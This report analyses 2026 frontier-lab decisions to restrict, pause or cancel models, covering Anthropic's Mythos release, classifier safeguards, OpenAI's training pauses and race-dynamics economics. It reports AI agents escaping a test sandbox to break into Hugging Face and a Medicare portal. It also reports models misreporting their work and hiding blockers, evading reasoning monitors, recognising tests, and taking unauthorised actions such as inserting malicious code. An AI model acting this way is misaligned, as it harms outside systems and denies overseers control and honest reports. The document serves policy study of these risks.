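OpenAI had begun restricting some cybersecurity tools before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In February it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies security workers' identities and lets them make requests its models would otherwise refuse. On 14 April it opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model modified to refuse fewer requests, and offered it only to vetted users.

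| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations that Anthropic chose |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
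| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |

Anthropic kept the public from using Mythos Preview for any purpose, while OpenAI restricted only the versions of its models with looser safeguards and sold its main models to everyone. OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for those main models and expected similar ones to be enough for the stronger models it was about to release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as an attempt to handle similar risks by spreading the tools more widely among defenders.

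GPT-5.5 followed 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates it High in cybersecurity, but not Critical, the level that GPT-6 Astra reached later in the year. AISI also tested GPT-5.5, and by OpenAI's account it was about as good as Mythos Preview. It had the best overall score on short tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error, and it completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. If they were equally capable, Mythos Preview would still have at least three of the four successes about 29% of the time.

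Mythos Preview may still have been better at attacking real software. Anthropic reports that the model developed many working exploits without human help, while GPT-5.5 did not independently produce a complete attack on the hardened software in OpenAI's tests. But the labs ran different tests, so the comparison is rough.

OpenAI released a near-equivalent of Mythos Preview to the public within the nine weeks, though with safeguards and on its own servers. Its most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went only to selected defenders. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable.

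No lab appears to have published the weights of an equivalent model in those weeks. The strongest Chinese model at the time was the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% on a difficult cybersecurity test, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity. AISI did not predict that the same gap would apply to Mythos Preview, but if it did, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November.

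### Fable 5 and its safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model as Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, which lacks the public version's cybersecurity safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and planned to give a few biology researchers access later under separate rules.

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which Anthropic already used to block help with biological weapons. The new ones screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice.

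In early data, Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus. This figure measures how often the limit inconvenienced users, not how many dangerous requests got through. The rate also varied widely between users, because Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus. A biologist would have run into the limit constantly.

The outside testing is better evidence of safety. Participants in a reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Other outside testers had not found one for long tasks either, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make finding them so slow and expensive that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely.

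Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building highly capable AI, at first without telling users when the limit applied. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic began notifying users after AI researchers reacted angrily. The limit could slow dangerous research, but it could also slow Anthropic's competitors.

### The June suspension and the limits that remained

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A source told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

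Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed no special danger, since every other model the company tried could write the same code, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive, also thought the government had overreacted, though Anthropic itself had shown her the Amazon report. Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls, a change Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

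Anthropic did not choose this suspension, so it was not restraint. The suspension also made it less clear that Anthropic alone was setting the remaining limits on Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved on 26 June, and it continued to coordinate with officials on giving access to others.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals can apply for looser safeguards. It has three tiers, all of which cover Mythos 5.1 and later models, and Glasswing's members move into one of them. Far more people could now apply than in April, but Anthropic still decided who qualified. The same rules apply to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November. By then the restriction had lasted seven months, though since June it had kept the public only from certain uses of Mythos.

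### Were the safeguards ready, or were rivals too close?

Anthropic says it released Fable 5 once its safeguards were good enough. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

The best support for this is what Anthropic wrote on 7 April, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. It wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but said it first had to develop safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. Two months later it released a model with such safeguards and published test results for them. It had also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the last month by moving staff from other teams.

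The evidence that competition ended the restraint is circumstantial. Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5, and just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. A company preparing to sell shares would want its best product on the market. Anthropic also wrote that it prioritized releasing Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking too much. A lab with no rivals could have taken several more months to train its classifiers to distinguish medical researchers from people planning attacks.

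But if Anthropic had only wanted to match GPT-5.5, it could have released Mythos Preview in late April with the safeguards it already had. Instead, it waited, built stronger ones and kept the less guarded version restricted. Its concern about safeguards is therefore a better explanation than competition for what it released. Competition may well have affected the release date, and it is a plausible reason the first safeguards were so blunt.

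By June Anthropic had a reasonable answer to the danger of the public misusing its own model. It had made less progress on the danger that prompted Project Glasswing, which was that similar abilities would spread before defenders had repaired their software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that Anthropic released the model publicly less than three months after finding that no existing safeguards were sufficient. That is a short time for a lab to build new defences, and very little time for thousands of organisations to install repairs.

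### Computing power, publicity and money

Cost also gave Anthropic a reason to wait. According to The Information, Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post in which it called Mythos very expensive to run and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release." It seems to have done so, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 60% less than the $25 and $125 that Mythos Preview cost once the free credits ran out.

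The business newsletter Stratechery made this argument soon after the April announcement, in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Its central point is that a chip running Mythos can't also serve another customer, and Anthropic was already short of chips. The company's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and its service had become less reliable. Parekh's *AI* describes the company scrambling for capacity and agreeing to use an entire data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

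Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably cost Anthropic less than it appeared to, because the chips could earn money running other models. But a shortage of chips can't explain the whole policy. Anthropic could have rationed the model by price, selling it to anyone willing to pay $125, but instead it gave away up to $100 million of use. The shortage also can't explain the limits that remained after June. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 and sells at the same price, so keeping customers on the guarded version would save no computing power.

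Stratechery also suggests that a limited release protects Anthropic's prices by making the model harder to copy. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. This motive probably played some part, given that Fable 5 came with a classifier against distillation. Preventing copying is also partly a safety motive, because a copy might have no safeguards.

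Stratechery considers it typical of Anthropic to promote a model by dwelling on its dangers. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The announcement got attention, and OpenAI afterwards sent some of its investors a note stressing that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic. But AISI's tests suggest that the danger was real, and even Stratechery supported using the model to repair software before attackers had a comparable one.

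Anthropic probably earned little directly from restricted access during the nine weeks, since it expected its credits to cover a substantial part of the use. It gave no revenue figure when it announced the project. The indirect benefits may have been larger, because some of the world's biggest technology companies spent two months building its model into their security work, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud services.

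### Removing the knowledge instead

Classifiers work only while a lab controls the computers that run its model. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it instead tried leaving cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would probably have been less effective because, as AISI notes, people who have the weights can often undo such training easily. However, leaving the material out may also make the model worse at defensive security work, which needs many of the same skills.

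Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can download them and try to train the missing knowledge back in. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's classifiers within three weeks of the government's order, but Moonshot cannot update the copies that people have already downloaded.

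## OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In September it cancelled the model due to follow Astra. No rival had promised to wait, and Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause. OpenAI held back on training as well as release, which few labs had done before, but each delay was short. OpenAI released a replacement for the cancelled model to the public seven weeks after news of the cancellation.

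### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The models were running as agents, which means they could use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The tasks came from ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack flawed software. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that they escaped and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

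*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal during another test in June. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during testing, but they did not need to escape because someone had accidentally connected them to the internet.

These incidents gave labs a reason to restrain training as well as release, because the harm happened before any customer had used the models. The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If a model can raise its score by breaking out of the sandbox, training may teach it to do so, even if the lab never releases the model.

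OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. This suggests that OpenAI had protected its customers' sessions better than its own experiments.

### What stopped and what continued

After the incident, OpenAI paused "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems, monitor them more closely and set stricter standards for the models' behaviour. It then resumed smaller-scale work but kept some larger reinforcement learning runs on hold.

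OpenAI's second worry was about Astra itself. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a halt at that level until safeguards were ready, so the company was partly following its own rules when it slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of cybersecurity.

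| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What it continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July incident | Certain frontier training, including some of Astra's | Other training, and sales of its existing models |
| Until 28 August | Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| From 28 August | Some small experimental runs | The large frontier run |
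| From 3 September | Most access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
| From 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Updates to cheaper models, and work on GPT-6.2 |

The large run was on hold for at most 58 days, the time from the beginning of July to 28 August. OpenAI had published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, so its customers waited eight weeks for the next flagship. They might have waited less without the pauses, but this was still a short gap between models by ordinary standards.

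Stanciuc also wrote in late September that OpenAI had suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools. The article doesn't date the suspension, so it may be the summer pause rather than a new one.

### How ready GPT-6 Astra was

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert tests the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

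OpenAI had made progress on the two dangers it had named: criminals misusing the model and the model acting without permission. On a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers could still block some of the requests Astra did not refuse.

OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident to measure unauthorised behaviour. It gave each model very hard or impossible tasks, along with a tempting target that the model was not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of tests according to OpenAI's account of 1 September, or 48% according to the launch announcement. Astra did not go after the target in any test.

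A score of zero does not prove that a model never misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 tests, for example, its true rate could still be almost 1%, and customers run such models on millions of tasks. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI's best way to check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

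*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review of OpenAI's evidence, argues that the company treated some behaviours as good news when they may be warning signs. OpenAI disagreed, saying that Astra evaded its monitors mostly when instructed to and violated fewer restrictions overall. Both could be right about the tests they cite. By 3 September, OpenAI had dealt with much of the original concern. It had also learned that its means of checking was getting weaker, but it did not delay the release over that.

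### Anthropic's opposite answer

On 14 August, between OpenAI's first warning and its fuller account of the pauses, Anthropic published the Risk Report in which it concluded that it did not need to pause. It argued that its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might warrant a pause like OpenAI's. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip," because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

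The companies were in different positions, since OpenAI had an unreleased model that might be Critical and had just suffered a serious security failure. But tests by the UK's AI Security Institute cast doubt on Anthropic's confidence. During cybersecurity exercises, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios reports that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two from GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts aren't rates, since the institute may have tested one model more than the other, and the models may not have had their usual safeguards. Still, the results give no reason to think that Anthropic had less cause for concern.

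OpenAI could also have used Anthropic's statement as an excuse to resume its large run, but it kept the run on hold for another two weeks. In the payoff table at the start of this report, a lab that waits while its rival continues gets the worst result, so waiting must have been more attractive to OpenAI than it is in the table.

Part of the answer is that much of the harm from another break-in would have fallen on OpenAI itself. The table leaves out accidents that harm the lab that causes them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A lab in that position may do better by stopping for a few weeks, whatever its rivals do. By the same logic, it has less reason to stop for dangers that would mainly harm other people.

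### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It designed the model to handle harder tasks with less human help. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had called off the release, and the company confirmed this to Reuters. The news came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where a company would normally want to show a new flagship model.

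According to the *Journal*, GPT-6.1 was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization." Jain also faulted how it reported its work to users. OpenAI decided not to release it and to focus on making later models safer.

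The two failings are worse together. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a company's customer records deletes some it had no permission to touch. The company can restore them from a backup the same day if the agent reports the deletion, but if it reports only that the job is finished, nobody may notice until the backup has expired.

GPT-6.1's improvement may have made its failings more likely. An agent that has learned to persist is more likely to look for a way around a restriction than one that gives up easily. Jain did not say this had happened, but if it did, OpenAI will face the same trade-off whenever it trains a model to work longer without help.

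Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone was debating it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford was pleased that a company would stop a release, but said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions, and evidence that any improvement would hold outside the tests that had revealed the problem.

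Baronchelli's comparison also suggests a commercial reason for the cancellation. A carmaker that sells bad brakes loses customers, and so may a lab whose agent lies to the people paying for it. GPT-6.1's dishonesty would have harmed OpenAI's own users first, whereas misuse of GPT-2 would mostly have harmed people who had never dealt with the company. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI acted to protect the public than it would be if the model had worked perfectly for its buyers.

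### How GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same measures

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. It had stopped GPT-6.1 over concerns about whether the model stayed within authorised tasks and reported honestly. GPT-6.2 was not clearly better at either than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card, which found that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving long agentic tasks. These tests covered more than staying within scope, but the results suggest that GPT-6.2 was about as likely to do so as the September model.

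Both models reported on their work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, more often leaving out obstacles they knew about. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which it calls "blocker deception" because a blocker is something that prevents a model from finishing a task. For example, an agent that cannot open a database it needs for a test might skip the test and report that the program is ready.

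The New Stack, a software news site, reported that OpenAI's tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra to be twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026) cautions in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* that the headline doesn't specify what Astra was compared with. The initial rate also matters. A rise from 1% to 2% would mean one more hidden failure in every 100 such tasks, while a rise from 20% to 40% would mean 20 more and make the model's reports nearly useless.

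OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its work less honestly than its predecessor, then released GPT-6.2, which had a similar fault. The two decisions may still have been consistent, since GPT-6.1 may have done much worse, or may have told outright lies where GPT-6.2 leaves things out. But OpenAI had not published a minimum honesty score that both models had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether it held GPT-6.2 to the same standard as GPT-6.1 or to a lower one.

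Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly but saw the results as a sign that the company was losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra seemed more aware than GPT-6 Astra that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. If a model becomes more capable but its alignment scores stay the same, the company is relying on the same level of good behaviour to prevent worse accidents.

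OpenAI took some care with the release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, an early version rarely refused requests to evade the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. With the classifiers on, the model had already refused all these requests, so the fault would not have reached ordinary users, but the fix added a second layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch, which left OpenAI little time to act on any new findings.

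### What the delays cost OpenAI

OpenAI seems to have kept its place at the frontier over the summer. When GPT-6 Astra came out, its competitors included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra beat Fable 5.1 and the Gemini model on most of the tests OpenAI published. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, but Astra was at least competitive after the pauses.

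OpenAI faced stronger competition in the autumn. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models by their combined scores on many tests, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). Google had opened that model only to selected users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra debuted in second place, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园).

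| Model | Developer | Artificial Analysis score, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |

If GPT-6.1 had been as capable as GPT-6.2, releasing it in October would have put OpenAI two points ahead of Google until Fable 5.2 came out. Without the cancellation, OpenAI might therefore have led one ranking for a few weeks. The cancellation did not cause OpenAI's second place in November, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by then and was still behind.

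Rankings are weak evidence about customers or revenue. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout, and it published system cards for cheaper models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Customers were missing only an upgrade. If that upgrade would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10%, getting the increase seven weeks late would have lost the company about 1.3% of a year's revenue, not counting any customers who left for good.

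OpenAI charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, possibly because of pressure from rivals or just because the model was cheaper to run. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $4 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, 15% as much as Fable 5.2. But GeekPark reports poor early reviews, with complaints that the model was unstable and communicated badly. Eight minutes after launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer advised against using it. These reviews suggest that releasing GPT-6.1, if it was worse, could have done OpenAI more commercial damage than cancelling it did.

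### Whether this was restraint that held

No rival's launch appears to have ended either the training pauses or the ban on GPT-6.1. OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new security requirements in place, though it had written those requirements itself. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, and OpenAI still did not release GPT-6.1. Google's launch did not prompt the release of GPT-6.2 either, since SecureBio had received that model two days earlier. General pressure to keep up may still have shortened OpenAI's whole schedule.

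However, cancelling GPT-6.1 required little sacrifice from OpenAI. GPT-6.1 was due in October and GPT-6.2 arrived on 17 November, so customers got a new flagship only 17 to 47 days later than planned. The September review of GPT-6 Astra claimed that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could do most of the training for such a model within a week. If so, OpenAI threw away far less work than a lab would by abandoning a model it had spent a year building. As labs release models more often, they lose less by cancelling any one of them, so a cancellation becomes weaker evidence of what a lab would give up for safety.

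The training pause is more impressive, because a lab that stops training also delays its later models. But OpenAI paused only some of its training, most of it briefly, and had said publicly from the start that it would eventually release Astra. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. By this measure, a two-week pause can be adequate. OpenAI appears from the outside to have met its own standard for containing its experiments, but its release of GPT-6.2 leaves real doubt about its standard for honesty.

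Freedman told Axios that the length of future pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to verify alignment internally. OpenAI's results suggest that verification is getting harder, since each Astra release was better at evading the monitors than the model before it. A lab that waits until it is sure of a model may therefore have to wait far longer than two weeks.

### The case for slowing down together

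People at the labs have said they need outside help to wait that long. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. Axios reports that by August the frontier companies had settled on "pacing" as a milder word than "pausing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

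In the November essay announcing Anthropic's own release pause, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block dangerous training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary waiting period of 14 days. The two periods don't cover exactly the same models, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits the company's restraint.

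Critics suspect that such proposals protect the companies making them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Barez warned in September that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit.

The charge is strongest against rules with a high fixed cost. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $40 million. The charge is weaker against a waiting period for only the most capable models, because that would slow the leaders and give everyone behind them time to catch up. Lawmakers could reduce the burden of fixed costs by exempting small companies, and could write the rules without letting the labs choose the terms.

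Others doubt that the labs' appeals will achieve much. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see," and wanted governments to lead. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause." OpenAI stopped a large training run for weeks that summer while its main rival carried on, and still released one of the best models in the world in September. This supports Aguirre's point about the limits of acting alone, but it also weakens any claim that a lab can do nothing until the law changes.

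## Why a rival's move changes a lab's choice

After ChatGPT came out, Google lowered its standards and announced a chatbot within ten weeks. When Anthropic declined to pause in August 2026, OpenAI still kept its large training run on hold for another two weeks. So a rival's move can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Economic theory suggests some reasons for the difference, and evidence from inside the companies suggests others.

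### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models caution as a matter of degree, whereas a two-by-two payoff table treats it as all or nothing. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability, *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety cancels a unit of capability in the race. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

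Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level alone, all the teams choose the same level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, so it costs *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

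*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the winner whose system fails. Each therefore has less to lose by cutting precautions, while the extra speed is worth as much as before.

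In the model, if all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a rival narrows the lead to 0.1, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 90%.

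The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* equal to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In all four rows, the race is more dangerous when the teams know how close it is. AI labs publish their test scores and outside firms rank their models, so each lab knows a good deal about its rivals' public models but less about their internal ones.

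These percentages are not forecasts. They depend heavily on the level of enmity: halving it removes the danger for two teams that know nothing, and nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic. An enmity of 1 seems far too high for ordinary commercial rivalry, since a company with the second-best chatbot can still make a lot of money. Labs may also compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as Askell and colleagues point out, in which case a lab that loses one round can try again.

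### When customers and courts reward caution

Askell and colleagues accept that a race can erode safety, but ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom. They think the most plausible answer is that companies in older industries lose more by selling unsafe products than AI companies do. Customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, a failure damages the maker's reputation, victims can sue, and regulators can impose penalties.

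If rewards of this kind offset half the speed a team loses by being careful, the equilibrium safety level in the race model would double to 2*μ*/(*ne*). With *μ* and *e* equal to 1, teams in a two-team race would choose complete safety, and teams in a five-team race would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

However, Askell and colleagues expected these rewards to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and developers and regulators may not know either. Many victims of an AI accident would not be customers. Companies may move abroad to avoid national regulation. If AI advances suddenly, customers and courts may react too late.

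Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets and liability together encourage care better for small accidents involving a company's own customers than for catastrophes. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most a quarter of what the accident cost. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in recommending insurance, but this limit on liability applies whether or not insurance is the right remedy.

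OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the argument that labs are careful because they fear losing customers or being sued, since the model would have misled paying customers. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview fits it less well, because many of the victims of that model's misuse would not have been Anthropic's customers. That fear therefore can't be the only thing that makes a lab careful.

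*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years, meaning more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their estimate fell to between 5% and 10% when they assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic precautions. These are opinions about how much harm competition will do, and they don't show how it changes a lab's decision.

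### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 players.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each round also paid the players 1 unit each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and 2.4 to the Unsafe player and 0.6 to the Safe one if they differed. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

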